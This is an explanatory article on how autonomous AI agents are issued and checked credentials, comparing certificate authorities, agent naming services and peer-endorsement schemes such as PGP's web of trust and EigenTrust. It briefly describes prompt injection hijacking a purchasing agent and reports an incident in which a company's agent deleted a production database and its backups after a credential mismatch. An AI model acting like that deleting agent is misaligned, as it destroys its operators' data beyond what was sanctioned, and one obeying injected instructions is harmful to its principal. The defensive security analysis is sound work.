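# Credentials for autonomous AI agents: certificate authorities, peer endorsement, and what happens when an issuer is compromised

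## What is a credential for an AI agent, and who relies on it?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out tasks with little human supervision. It might buy goods, book a flight or change a customer's records. A credential is a signed statement about an agent, such as whose agent it is or what it may do. Companies, websites and other agents check the credential before dealing with the agent, because requests over the internet look much the same whoever sends them.

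Somebody has to sign that statement, and there are two main ways to arrange this. A certificate authority is an organisation whose signature ties a public key (explained below) to a name, and everybody else has agreed beforehand to accept its signatures. Web browsers rely on certificate authorities every time they open a secure page. In peer endorsement, the participants vouch for one another without a central organisation, roughly as people do with references. Either way, whoever checks the credential is trusting a signer who may have lied or lost control of the signing key to a hacker.

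### The retailer and the freight company

A retailer might run a purchasing agent and let it spend up to 5,000 dollars on its own. When the agent needs forty cartons of lamps moved from a port to a warehouse, it finds a freight company the retailer has never used and hires that company's booking agent. The booking agent reserves space on a truck and sends a bill.

The retailer is the principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The issuer is whoever signed the purchasing agent's credential. The issuer could be a certificate authority, the retailer's own authorisation server (a computer that grants access permissions), or another firm that has traded with the agent and vouches for it. The freight company is the relying party, meaning the one that checks the credential and acts on it. If the credential is false, the freight company has a truck waiting and nobody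 to bill, even though it had no control over how carefully the issuer guarded its keys.

The roles can swap within a single deal. Before it pays, the purchasing agent needs to check that the booking agent belongs to the freight company, so here the retailer is the relying party. If the booking agent passes part of the job to a customs broker's agent, it also passes on some of the retailer's authority, which is called delegation.

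### Keys and signatures

Credentials depend on pairs of numbers called keys. The purchasing agent's software generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it can give to anyone. The software uses the private key to make signatures, and anyone who has the public key can check them.

A toy version of RSA, an old signature scheme still in wide use, shows how this works. Suppose the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. The software first reduces the message ("move forty cartons, 4,800 dollars") to a short number called a digest, here 4. To sign, the agent raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. To check it, the freight company cubes 16, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the digest. If someone had changed 4,800 to 48,000 on the way, the message's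 digest would almost certainly have been different and would not have matched that 4.

Anyone can break the toy key, because 33 is 3 times 11 and the private key can be computed from those two factors. Real RSA keys typically replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits, and nobody has shown a practical way to factor a well-chosen number of that size on today's computers.

The credential is a message of this kind, signed by the issuer. It contains the agent's public key and a statement such as "whoever holds the matching private key is the retailer's purchasing agent and may spend up to 5,000 dollars until Friday". The booking agent checks the issuer's signature using the issuer's public key, which it must already have and accept. A public key that a relying party accepts without further proof is called a trust anchor. The booking agent then sends the purchasing agent a random number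 to sign and checks the signature against the public key in the credential. The number must be new each time so that an eavesdropper can't replay an old answer.

Many agents skip this last step. They carry an API key or a bearer token, a string of characters that a service accepts from any person or program that sends it. In an August 2026 blog post, *Back to the Future*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) criticised this practice because such strings do not prove identity and people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST thinks an existing protocol, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, can prevent many of the problems that follow from token theft by tying a token to a private key.

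Even a valid signature shows only that software with access to the private key signed these particular bytes. The freight company can't learn from it whether the retailer needs lamps, whether the agent misread a stock report, or whether a fraudster talked the agent into placing the order.

### Identification, authentication, authorisation, accountability

Logging in to a website combines several things that are worth distinguishing. Identification names the party, here the retailer's purchasing agent number 17. Authentication proves that the party really is number 17, in this case with the signed random number. Authorisation determines what number 17 may do, such as spend up to 5,000 dollars. Accountability means being able to establish afterwards who sent the truck to the wrong port and who pays for it. Security engineers also use the term non-repudiation, which means that the responsible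 party cannot plausibly deny having acted.

An agent can pass on one of these and fail on another. The purchasing agent may authenticate correctly and still have no authority to place a $6,000 order. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes a real case in which an agent's authority was far too wide. In May 2026 an agent at PocketOS, a software company serving automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and responded by deleting the whole production database and its backups. The chief executive attributed this to the agent's blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone. If that is right, better proof of which agent was acting would not have prevented the deletion.

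Accountability is a special case because an agent is not a legal person and cannot be sued, so someone else has to answer for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes identity binding, which means authenticating a legal identity, such as a person or a corporation, and then linking it to the agent or its actions. The paper compares this to the way number plates and registries connect cars to drivers. It is a catalogue of research directions, so it supports the idea with arguments but does not test a working system.

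The link can stay private. A trusted intermediary could hold the retailer's name and release it only if there is a legal claim, much as internet providers hand over customer details in a criminal investigation. The freight company might only need to know that a real business is responsible for the bill. Chan and colleagues concede that even this requires collecting information about users, which attackers could steal, and that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers. They conclude that identity binding won't suit every use.

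A credential also needs to make clear which agent it is about. The retailer might run ten copies of the same purchasing agent, each with different tools and a different history, and they may behave differently. Chan and colleagues therefore want an identifier for each running copy, which they call an instance. The tokens in common use don't identify instances well. A token from OAuth, the standard that lets people grant one service access to another, works for one service at a time. It cannot link what an agent did at the freight company to what it did at an insurer, or a helper agent's actions to the agent that created the helper.

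### Lending the agent a password

The quickest way to give the purchasing agent some authority is to hand it the purchasing manager's username and password. NIST describes this practice as already common among individuals and employees.

If the manager's account can commit 200,000 dollars and change the company's bank details, the agent that borrows it can do both. The 5,000-dollar limit is only in the agent's instructions, which the freight company can't see, so it can't enforce the limit. The freight company's records show the manager's name whether the manager or the agent placed an order. If the retailer later disputes an order, the manager can blame the agent, and the freight company has no evidence to contradict that. Changing the password to revoke the agent's access also locks out the manager.

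Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, proposes an alternative in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). He would give every agent its own identity. An agent that does a standing job for the business acts under that identity alone. When it does a task for one person, each request also carries that person's identity, the agent can do only what both of them are allowed to do, and both names go in the log. So the purchasing agent's limit is 1,000 dollars on a job for a junior buyer with that limit, and 5,000 dollars on a job for the manager. Thakker offers no measurements, but the reasoning about what can be distinguished in a log doesn't depend on them.

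NIST is wary of relying on a human to approve each step. People who see too many requests start clicking "allow" by reflex, and an approval given that way is poor evidence that anyone authorised the purchase. Attackers already exploit this habit by flooding users with login prompts until they give in.

This is harder to fix for consumers than for companies. A company can require its own agents to have their own credentials, but a shop has no such control over its customers' agents. If customers share their passwords with agents, the shop may not be able to tell the agents from humans. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, is in the early stages of looking at agent credentials that are tied to the agents' users.

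### What a credential could claim, and who would know

A credential can carry any claim an issuer is willing to sign. Chan and colleagues suggest including the tools an agent can use, its capabilities, how much autonomy its user has given it, and how it handles sensitive information. They leave open who should make each claim and how to verify it. For the purchasing agent, the answers vary considerably by claim.

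| Claim | Who could know it | What the freight company can check alone |
|---|---|---|
| The agent belongs to the retailer | The retailer, or an issuer that checked the retailer's identity and its control of the key | Only that an issuer it accepts signed the claim |
| The agent may spend 5,000 dollars | The retailer, which decides the limit | That this one order is under the limit |
| The agent runs on a particular model | The agent's operator, perhaps its cloud provider | Very little from the agent's messages |
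| The agent passed a security test | Whoever ran the test, for the version tested | Nothing, unless it can repeat the test |
| The agent deletes customer addresses after use | The operator, or an auditor with access to its systems | Nothing directly |
| The agent will never misuse its authority | Nobody | Nothing |

The spending limit is an unusual claim because the retailer makes it true by granting it. The only thing left to check is whether the signature comes from someone entitled to commit the retailer's money. But if the retailer meant 5,000 dollars in total, someone also has to keep a running count, because the signed statement doesn't record what the agent has spent. Otherwise, the freight company could accept an order for 4,800 dollars without knowing that the agent had spent 4,900 at a packaging firm an hour earlier.

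A certificate based on test results can quickly become out of date, since the retailer might switch to another model, add a tool or rewrite the agent's instructions the day after the test. Chan and colleagues note that even recent evaluations of AI systems can mislead in subtle ways. They say that a certificate should contain only claims that someone can feasibly know, given the state of the science, and doubt that anyone can yet put useful bounds on whether an agent will ever break a safety rule. If issuers certify such things anyway, relying parties get a false sense of security. Sometimes it is easier to check an agent's work than its general reliability. For example, a client can run tests on the code that a programming agent delivers. The freight company can protect itself more crudely by asking for payment in advance.

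A relying party also needs to know whether the issuer did any checking. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, later called TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy practices. It claimed to verify the sites' privacy policies but often did no checks. They cite a 2009 study by Edelman, which found that sites with the company's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. A relying party that treated the certificate as a good sign would therefore have done worse than one that ignored it. The likely reason is adverse selection, because a certificate that is easy to get is most useful to sites that couldn't earn trust any other way.

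### Five failures

The failures below differ in which party has failed, but in each one the freight company can check every signature correctly and still be misled.

A hijacked agent has its own key and a genuine credential, but it follows an outsider's instructions. This usually happens through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data the agent reads, such as a supplier's product page, and the agent obeys them. The purchasing agent might then send $4,900 worth of lamps to the attacker's warehouse without exceeding its limit. Thakker, quoted in Help Net Security, warns that neither short-lived credentials nor a proxy that keeps credentials away from the agent will stop a hijacked agent from misusing its legitimate access.

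A thief who steals an agent's key can sign as the purchasing agent from another computer, possibly while the real agent keeps working normally. Thakker's measures do help in this case, because a credential that expires in ten minutes is of little use to the thief after that, and one tied to the machine that requested it is useless on any other.

An issuer is compromised when an outsider gains the power to issue credentials in its name. The outsider can then invent an agent, name the retailer as its owner and set its spending limit at $500,000, all without access to the retailer's systems. The retailer may not find out until the bills arrive.

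A dishonest issuer misuses its own power to issue credentials, for money or under pressure from someone else. Its false credentials may look identical to a hacker's, but it has reason to hide them, whereas an honest issuer that discovers a break-in has reason to find and withdraw them. TRUSTe's case is roughly similar, although skipping checks is a lesser offence than signing statements one knows to be false.

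The equivalent in a peer network is a group of colluding endorsers, who agree to vouch for one another or for a fraudulent newcomer so that the newcomer looks well connected. One person can also pose as many endorsers through a Sybil attack, which uses false identities to gain influence in a system that counts identities. Chan and colleagues cite a similar case in which someone generated music synthetically, streamed it from multiple fake accounts, and defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars. If the freight company accepts any agent with twenty endorsements, someone who can easily create endorsers can meet that requirement.

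### Official guidance so far

NIST began a project on agent identity in February 2026 with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper consists mostly of questions, such as how organisations should issue, update and revoke an agent's keys, how to restrict an agent to the access it needs when its actions are hard to predict, and how an agent can prove its authority for one specific action. It also lists existing standards that the project might build on, including OAuth and SPIFFE (a framework for giving cryptographic identities to running software).

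Booth and colleagues initially concentrate on agents inside an enterprise, where the enterprise has more control, and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. NIST's scope therefore includes a retailer that manages its own purchasing agent, but not yet a freight company that deals with a stranger's agent. The choice between certificate authorities and peer endorsement matters most with external agents.

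There is wide agreement that an agent should have its own identity. The August post from NIST and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry paper from April, both take this position. A vendor's blog post, *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, attributes similar advice to the US National Security Agency, including that systems should refuse any agent whose key is missing from a trusted registry. Some of this agreement comes from companies that sell identity products, but the argument about borrowed passwords does not depend on them. Practice is some way behind the advice. In its answer to a parallel NIST request for information, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a mismatch between the detailed results that agents expect from identity systems and what those systems have implemented so far.

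On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, apparently the same guidance that its August post called a draft. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which Booth (2026) wrote with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE, was published on 27 October and sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and humans should be involved when the stakes are higher. An agent's permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to attempt, and its actions should be recorded in a log that it cannot alter.

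NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. This is compatible with the August post, which presented established standards as the foundation for future agent protocols, but a company that adopts today's standards in full will still have gaps. Biometric Update reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 responses and that NIST plans demonstrations in both enterprise and consumer settings, a broader scope than in February. A practice guide with worked examples is to follow. An executive order of September 2026 requires NIST to write "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI", so a search for these documents may need the new term.

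On 1 December, IT Brew quoted David Soto, chief information security officer at the security company Trellix, who called the government's efforts "barely starting". He wants agencies to amend their existing rules to state what each rule means when an AI agent is the one acting.

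## How does a certificate authority vouch for an agent?

A certificate authority (CA) vouches for an agent by signing a credential called a certificate. Most designs for agents use X.509, the certificate format websites have used for decades. Suppose the retailer owns the domain lampshop.example and wants a certificate for purchasing agent number 17. The freight company should be able to check the certificate even though the two firms have never dealt with each other.

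### Issuing the certificate

The agent's software generates a key pair. It then puts the public key and the name it wants into a file, called a certificate signing request, and signs the file with the private key. The signature proves to the certificate authority that the applicant holds the matching private key. Without this proof, an impostor could copy the agent's public key, get a certificate for it under his own name, and claim the agent's signed orders as his.

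Next, the CA must check that the applicant is entitled to the name. For domain names, software can do this using a protocol called ACME. The CA sends the applicant a random string, the applicant publishes a value based on it in the domain's Domain Name System (DNS, the internet's directory of names) records, and the CA looks for it there. Only someone who controls lampshop.example can make that change. The check needs no staff and can cost the applicant nothing, but the CA doesn't learn who runs lampshop.example or whether they pay their bills. To verify who runs it, the CA would need organisation validation, which compares the application with sources such as company registers.

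If the checks succeed, an intermediate CA usually signs the agent's certificate. A root CA has signed the intermediate's own certificate, and the freight company keeps the root's public key as its trust anchor. The root's private key is the most important one, and because the root signs so seldom, its operator can keep that key on a machine with no network connection. If a hacker steals the intermediate's key, the operator can set up a new intermediate without asking every relying party to change its trust anchor. In this example, the retailer runs the intermediate and calls it Lampshop CA.

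### Checking the chain

Agent 17 sends the freight company two certificates, its own and Lampshop CA's. Together with the root they form a chain, and the freight company's software checks several things about it:

1. Signatures. The root's public key must fit the signature on Lampshop CA's certificate, and Lampshop CA's public key must fit the signature on agent 17's.
2. Dates. Both certificates must be in force today.
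3. The right to sign. Lampshop CA's certificate needs a mark that allows its holder to issue certificates. Agent 17's certificate has no such mark, so the agent can't set itself up as a CA.
4. Path length, which is the number of further CAs that may stand between a CA and the agent.
5. Name constraints, which limit the names a CA can certify.
6. Revocation status, meaning whether an issuer has withdrawn either certificate early.

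If any check fails, the freight company should reject the certificate. If they all pass, agent 17 still has to sign a random number, because anyone can copy a certificate.

Suppose the root gave Lampshop CA a path length of zero, which means that no other CA is allowed below it. The retailer later creates a second CA for its Asian branch, signs that CA's certificate with Lampshop CA's key, and uses the new CA to certify agent 18. Every signature is correct, but the freight company has to reject agent 18 because the new CA is below Lampshop CA. The path length lets the root's operator keep control over who can issue certificates under the root.

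Without a name constraint, Lampshop CA could certify any name in the world, including the freight company's own. The root can prevent this by writing into Lampshop CA's certificate that it may only certify names at lampshop.example. Suppose Lampshop CA then signs two certificates:

| | First certificate | Second certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Name | lampshop.example/agent/purchasing-17 | quickfreight.example/agent/booking-3 |
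| Signatures and dates | Correct | Correct |
| Within the constraint | Yes | No |
| Result | Accepted | Rejected |

Someone who steals Lampshop CA's key can still certify fake agents for the retailer, but not for the freight company. However, under RFC 5280, the internet standard for X.509 certificates, each constraint applies to only one type of name. Web servers usually have DNS names, while most agent designs use URIs, which look like web addresses. If the root constrains only the DNS names Lampshop CA can certify, Lampshop CA can still certify an agent of any company under a URI.

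### Who decides which authorities count

The freight company needs a trust anchor before any of this can begin, and there are three main ways to arrange that.

One approach is to put a single root above all organisations. *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes an offline root that certifies only organisations' CAs, which then certify the organisations' agents. An agent's certificate would last an hour by default, and the root's would last 10 to 20 years. The root's operator decides which organisations can join, and an organisation that is refused has no other root to use. Raza Sharif works for the security company CyberSecAI, and APKI is an individual Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that expires after six months. The April version was due to expire on 10 October 2026.

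The web has many roots instead. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each maintain a trust store, a list of the roots that their software accepts. To be listed, a CA applies to each company and submits to audits. The freight company normally gets its list with its software and never looks at it. If one CA refuses the retailer, another may accept it. But by default every CA on the list can certify every domain, so the freight company's security depends on the most careless of them.

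In the third arrangement, each organisation runs its own CA and decides which others to accept. Two firms can exchange their CA certificates in a file called a trust bundle, or one firm's CA can sign a certificate for the other's CA (cross-signing). Name constraints are especially useful here because they let the freight company accept Lampshop CA for lampshop.example and nothing else. The difficulty is that each pair of companies needs its own agreement, so ten companies that all want to deal with one another need 45 agreements, and a thousand need 499,500.

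The preprint *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes something between the second and third arrangements: NANDA, an index that links registries belonging to companies, governments and others. Issuers would operate in separate zones of trust and could cross-sign one another, so the index would help agents find each other without one root having to certify them all.

Sharif's APKI also mixes arrangements. To protect against look-alike domains, he tells relying parties to reject agents from any organisation whose trust bundle they haven't already set up, and wants the two sides to confirm each other's identity separately beforehand. A freight company that had never heard of the retailer would have to refuse agent 17, even if both companies were under the same root. The precaution is sensible, but it gives up most of the benefit of a single root.

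### What an ordinary certificate leaves out

An agent can use the same kind of certificate as any other program. Sharif cites a March 2026 survey by HID Global, which sells identity products, in which 16% of enterprises were already issuing certificates to AI agents. The agent-specific designs mostly add information that ordinary certificates lack.

SPIFFE is older than today's agents, and companies use it to identify ordinary programs on their own systems. When a program starts, it has no secret to prove what it is, and a password stored in its files could be stolen. SPIFFE therefore has a service on the same machine examine the program from outside. The service might query the operating system for the account running the program or the software image it came from. If the results match the company's records, the program gets a short-lived certificate named with the company's domain and a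 path, such as /agent/purchasing-17. Identical copies of a program often share a name, so SPIFFE alone may not show which of the retailer's ten purchasing agents placed an order.

A SPIFFE name also has no standard place for the agent's authority or its legal owner. *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) adds a block of fields for both to a certificate with a SPIFFE name. The fields include the organisation accountable for the agent, the platform that runs it, a list of permitted actions, and a trust level from 0 to 4. An agent at level 0 may only read. Level 1 adds searches and summaries, level 2 lets the agent change records, and level 3 lets it spend money. Level 4 covers drastic actions, such as deleting production data, and requires a human's approval.

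Before booking the truck, the freight company would check that agent 17 has a trust level of at least 3 and that "purchase" is on its list of actions. Despite the name, a trust level mostly records what the owner has authorised. Sharif requires the CA to check that the request came from an authorised platform and that the organisation controls its domain, but the CA doesn't have to check whether the listed actions are appropriate. The certificate also has no field for an amount, so it can't include the retailer's 5,000-dollar limit. An APKI certificate could include it, because it can set a maximum per transaction and per period.

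Software that doesn't recognise the new fields will skip them and still accept the certificate. Sharif chose this so that existing systems would keep working, but an unprepared freight company might then treat a read-only agent like any other. The draft of 31 July 2026 also gives the block of fields two different identifying numbers, one in the section that defines it and another in the section on registration, so two programs could each follow the draft and fail to recognise each other's certificates. This is another individual draft, and it expires on 26 January 2027, so there is time to fix the mismatch.

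APKI replaces the five levels with a score from 0 to 100, which falls over time unless the agent does well:

current score = max(0, last score − hourly decay × hours elapsed)

Financial work needs a score of at least 80. Sharif awards up to 20 points for an agent's history and 80 for everything else, so a new purchasing agent with otherwise perfect marks would start at exactly 80. With a decay of two points an hour, which he calls typical, it would drop below the threshold almost immediately unless somebody reported a success. A bigger problem is that the issuing CA calculates the score from relying parties' reports, and in APKI that CA belongs to the agent's own organisation. The freight company would in effect be relying on the retailer's assessment of its own agent, although Sharif does allow the freight company to mark down another organisation's scores, for example by ten points.

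### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) seems to have come closest to wide use. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) proposed it as a universal directory for agents on different platforms. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) simplified the design and tied every agent to a domain name.

The retailer would apply to a registration authority, an organisation that checks applications and arranges the certificates. The authority confirms through ACME that the retailer controls purchasing.lampshop.example, obtains two certificates, and enters the registration in a transparency log, a public record of issued credentials. The retailer then adds DNS records so that others can find the agent and its log entry.

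A public CA, one that browsers accept, issues the first certificate for the domain. A private CA issues the second for a longer name that includes the software version, such as v1.0.0.purchasing.lampshop.example. A public CA can't issue the second because the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets rules for web certificates, doesn't allow URI names in publicly trusted server certificates. The freight company can check the first certificate with the trust store it already has, but has to install the private CA's root to check the second. ANS relies on the web's many roots for the agent's address and, at least initially, on one registry's root for its identity.

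The freight company can choose how much to check. Courtney and colleagues call the check "Bronze" if the client verifies only the web certificate, "Silver" if it also compares the certificate with a fingerprint in signed DNS records, and "Gold" if it checks the transparency log as well. These labels describe the client's checks, so the retailer can't advertise agent 17 as a Gold agent.

Each new version of the agent's software needs a new version number and a new identity certificate. These certificates can prove which version the retailer declared and when, which would help if the retailer changed its model after a security audit. They don't prove that the agent is now running the declared version, a problem Courtney and colleagues leave to future work.

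They also describe a company whose payment agent is about to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. A fraudster has registered a domain that resembles the supplier's and obtained a valid web certificate for it. The fraudster could also complete a basic ANS registration, which requires only a domain, a version, an address for the agent and a signing request. The payment agent would have to check for further evidence, such as organisation validation or a legal entity identifier (a standard code for a registered organisation), both of which are optional.

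ANS is in use, but its rules could still change. It has run in production since November 2025, according to Scott Courtney, a vice president at the domain-name seller GoDaddy, in EIN Presswire's *GoDaddy and HOL (Hashgraph Online) Propose Open Standards*. GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation* lists a production interface for registering agents and receiving both certificates. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced in June that it intended to launch ANS as an open standard. 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring* (2026), a press release in a GoDaddy campaign, reports that the foundation took in the project on 10 November and that ANS has eleven supporting organisations and seven specification documents. The project's home page, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes the published specifications as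 drafts under active development.

### A root for registries

In their preprint *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) combine a directory with a single root. Most of them work at the China Internet Network Information Center, which manages the .cn domain. In their design, the root keeps a list of approved registries and doesn't deal with individual agents. Registries check and register the agents. Resolvers, the third layer, answer queries such as "which agents can book freight?" using only data from approved registries.

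Each agent's name shows which registry checked it. An agent from abc.com that registers under the suffix atiagent.cn is named abc.com.atiagent.cn. If a registry turns out to be compromised or malicious, the root can signal all the resolvers to stop using it.

Zhang and colleagues built a prototype and tested it on Alibaba Cloud's agent platform. Registration took 58 milliseconds on average and discovery took 25, and the system handled more than 19,000 registrations and 29,000 queries a second. This suggests that a hierarchy needn't be slow. The measurements don't show whether a root would admit the right registries, and the designers point out that a correctly registered agent may still misuse its tools.

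### Certificates tied to an agent's tools

All of these certificates stay valid when someone gives the agent a new tool. The retailer could register agent 17 with a catalogue search and an ordering tool, and an employee could add a web browser the next day. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) calls this silent capability escalation and proposes a certificate that is valid only while the agent has its original set of tools.

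The issuer lists each tool's name, version, permissions and a digest of its code. It then computes a single digest of the whole list with the standard function SHA-256 and puts it in the certificate. When agent 17 asks for access, the verifier computes the digest of the agent's current tools and allows access only if it matches the one in the certificate. If the tools change, a person or organisation with the right authority has to approve the agent again. Ziling Zhou of Genupixel Technology reports in this preprint that verification takes about 97 microseconds in the basic version.

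The issuer can't see the code of closed-source tools, so the digest covers only their public descriptions, and a vendor could rewrite such a tool completely without affecting the certificate. The comparison also needs an accurate list of current tools, and if the retailer's servers supply it, the freight company is again trusting the retailer. The digest excludes the user's instructions and the agent's memory, so an agent manipulated by a prompt injection would still match its certificate.

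### For and against a hierarchy

The best argument for a hierarchy is that it works between strangers. If a thousand companies accept the same root, each enrols only once, so 1,000 enrolments replace the 499,500 separate agreements above. This matters more for agents than for a firm with a fixed list of partners, because agents may look for suppliers that their owners have never heard of.

A hierarchy also makes the CA answerable for its vetting. A public CA has to publish its procedures and let auditors inspect them, and the companies that run trust stores can drop it if it breaks the rules. Sharif's certificate profile would require the CA to record in each certificate how thoroughly it checked the agent, from confirming only the agent's name and key to investigating the organisation and how the agent operates. This would help prevent seals that certify nothing, if CAs report their checks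 truthfully.

Checks of domain control can be free, but someone has to pay for checks of organisations. ANS also requires a new registration after every code change. Courtney and colleagues admit that without special software, a developer making a one-line fix would have to create new keys, pass validation again, install a certificate and update DNS. They provide a software kit that reduces this to one command.

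The second objection is gatekeeping. A sole trader with no domain name can't register an agent with ANS, and one with no registered company may not pass organisation validation. The gatekeepers also have a commercial interest, as CircleID's headline *Every Agent Needs a Name, and the Domain Industry Would Like to Sell It* points out. This doesn't prove that ANS is badly designed, but it is a reason to look at who sets the fees and the rules of admission.

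Concentration of power seems to me the most serious of the three, because better software can't remove it.

The operator of a single root could cut off every agent a company runs by revoking one certificate after a break-in, a commercial dispute or a government order. Sharif wants APKI's root to be able to do this within 60 seconds but also to stay offline, so some connected system would probably have to hold that power. A company outside China might hesitate to depend on a root in Beijing, and a Chinese company might hesitate to depend on one in the United States.

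Courtney and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in ANS, where one company may run both the registration authority and the log meant to hold it accountable. They want competing registries under a standards body modelled on the CA/Browser Forum, but list this as future work. For now, their software kit installs the root of a single registry.

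## How can agents be vouched for by their peers?

The best-known example of peer endorsement is the web of trust, which long predates AI agents. *PGP Web of Trust*, an article on Linux.com, traces it to Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an encryption program released in 1991. PGP's users needed to know which key belonged to whom. They signed one another's keys instead of paying a certificate authority to confirm ownership, and these signatures formed the web.

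### Whose key it is, and whose judgement counts

When an insurer signs the retailer's key, it claims that the key belongs to the retailer. The freight company then has to decide how careful the insurer is about signing keys. The manual for GnuPG, a free program that works with PGP's format, has separate words for these two questions. A key has "validity" if it belongs to its supposed owner. "Trust" is confidence that the owner checks other people's keys properly before signing them. The freight company might have confirmed the insurer's key in person and still believe that the insurer signs keys without checking them.

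Users set their trust in each owner by hand, choosing between unknown, none, marginal and full. The software then works out which keys are valid. By default, a key has to meet two conditions:

1. The user has signed it, or one fully trusted owner has, or three marginally trusted owners have. The signers' own keys must also be valid.
2. The path of signatures from the user's key to this one has at most five steps.

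Suppose the freight company has personally checked and signed the keys of a customs broker, a packaging firm, an insurer and a warehouse. It trusts the broker fully and the other three marginally. Four more keys then turn up:

| Key | Who signed it | Valid for the freight company? |
|---|---|---|
| Printer's | Broker | Yes, one fully trusted signer is enough |
| Retailer's | Packaging firm, insurer | No, it needs a third marginal signer |
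| Carpenter's | Packaging firm, insurer, warehouse | Yes |
| Lamp maker's | Carpenter | No, the freight company hasn't set any trust in the carpenter |

The retailer can solve its problem by asking the warehouse to sign. The lamp maker can't do much, because the carpenter's signature has no effect until the freight company decides that the carpenter is a good judge of keys. If the company assigns the carpenter full trust, the lamp maker's key becomes valid at three steps. The depth limit would still exclude a key six steps away, even if the freight company fully trusted everyone in between. In *disjunct paths*, a 2005 thread on a GnuPG mailing list, one contributor gave a reason to be cautious about distance, which is that you no longer know the people after the first step or so.

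Users can change both numbers. GnuPG's manual recommends several short paths to anyone who wants strong evidence, but the user then has to check and sign more keys personally. Counting signers also assumes that they are different people. Jägenstedt (2013), in *How to find and verify a trust path?*, suggested giving every key marginal trust and requiring some number of signatures. The developer Daniel Kahn Gillmor replied that one person can hold many keys and so could supply all the signatures.

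### One score for everybody

Rating signers by hand is manageable with a few dozen contacts, but an agent that meets thousands of strangers would need software to do most of it. One option is to pool everyone's experience into a public score for each participant. Sepandar Kamvar and two colleagues at Stanford did this in *The EigenTrust Algorithm* (2003) to help users of file-sharing networks avoid peers that sent corrupted files.

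Each participant subtracts its bad dealings with another participant from its good ones, and counts a negative result as zero. It then divides by its total for everyone, so that the ratings it gives add up to 1. If c(i,j) is the rating that i gives j, and t(i) is i's current score, then j's next score is:

new t(j) = (1 − a) × [sum over all i of c(i,j) × t(i)] + a × p(j)

The first part adds up the ratings j received, giving more weight to those from participants with high scores. The second part gives a fixed share, a, to participants the network's designers trusted from the start, and p(j) is j's portion of that share. Since each participant's score depends on everyone else's, the software repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing.

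In this example, the retailer, the packaging firm and the broker each have one agent. The retailer has a balance of three good deals with the packaging firm and one with the broker, so it rates them 0.75 and 0.25. The packaging firm has a balance of five with each of the others and rates both 0.5. The broker has a balance of two with the retailer and minus one with the packaging firm, so it rates them 1 and 0. The designers trusted only the packaging firm at the start, and a is 0.2.

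| Round | Retailer | Packaging firm | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.440 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.304 | 0.440 | 0.256 |
| Settled | 0.353 | 0.412 | 0.235 |

In round 2, for example, the retailer gets 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.4), which is 0.4.

EigenTrust scores always add up to 1, so the retailer's final 0.353 is its share of the network's trust, not a 35% chance that it will pay its bills. In a network of a million agents, the average score is one millionth. The method also discards information. The broker's two good deals with the retailer count as a complete endorsement, while the packaging firm's five count as half of one. The broker's bad experience with the packaging firm is treated as if the two had never met. Someone also has to choose which participants to trust at the start, so EigenTrust still has a small central authority.

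Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, point out that EigenTrust assumes fairly stable identities, but an agent's owner can replace its code and keep its name. An agent could also earn a good score in one line of business and use it to cheat in another. They propose MG-EigenTrust, which tracks reputation by topic, but so far they have tested it only in their own simulations.

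Because agents change, *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) gives older evidence less weight. Its ranking, AgentRank-UC, combines how often others choose an agent with how well it performs. The paper suggests a half-life of one to seven days. At seven days, a job from three weeks ago counts for an eighth as much as one from today. In each period, callers would report their number of calls and successes, along with totals for quality, delay, cost and risk. A marketplace operator would collect the reports, audit perhaps 1% to 5% of them and compute the ranking. The freight company would therefore depend on the operator as well as on the agent's peers. This preprint also relies on its designers' simulations.

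### Starting from your own contacts

Alternatively, each relying party can start the calculation from participants it already trusts. This can be done with the method used by Advogato, a community website for free-software developers that Raph Levien launched in 1999. Members certified one another, and the site used the certifications to decide who could post. Advogato started from a handful of well-known members, called seeds, and applied the result to the whole site. The freight company could instead run the same calculation with itself as the seed.

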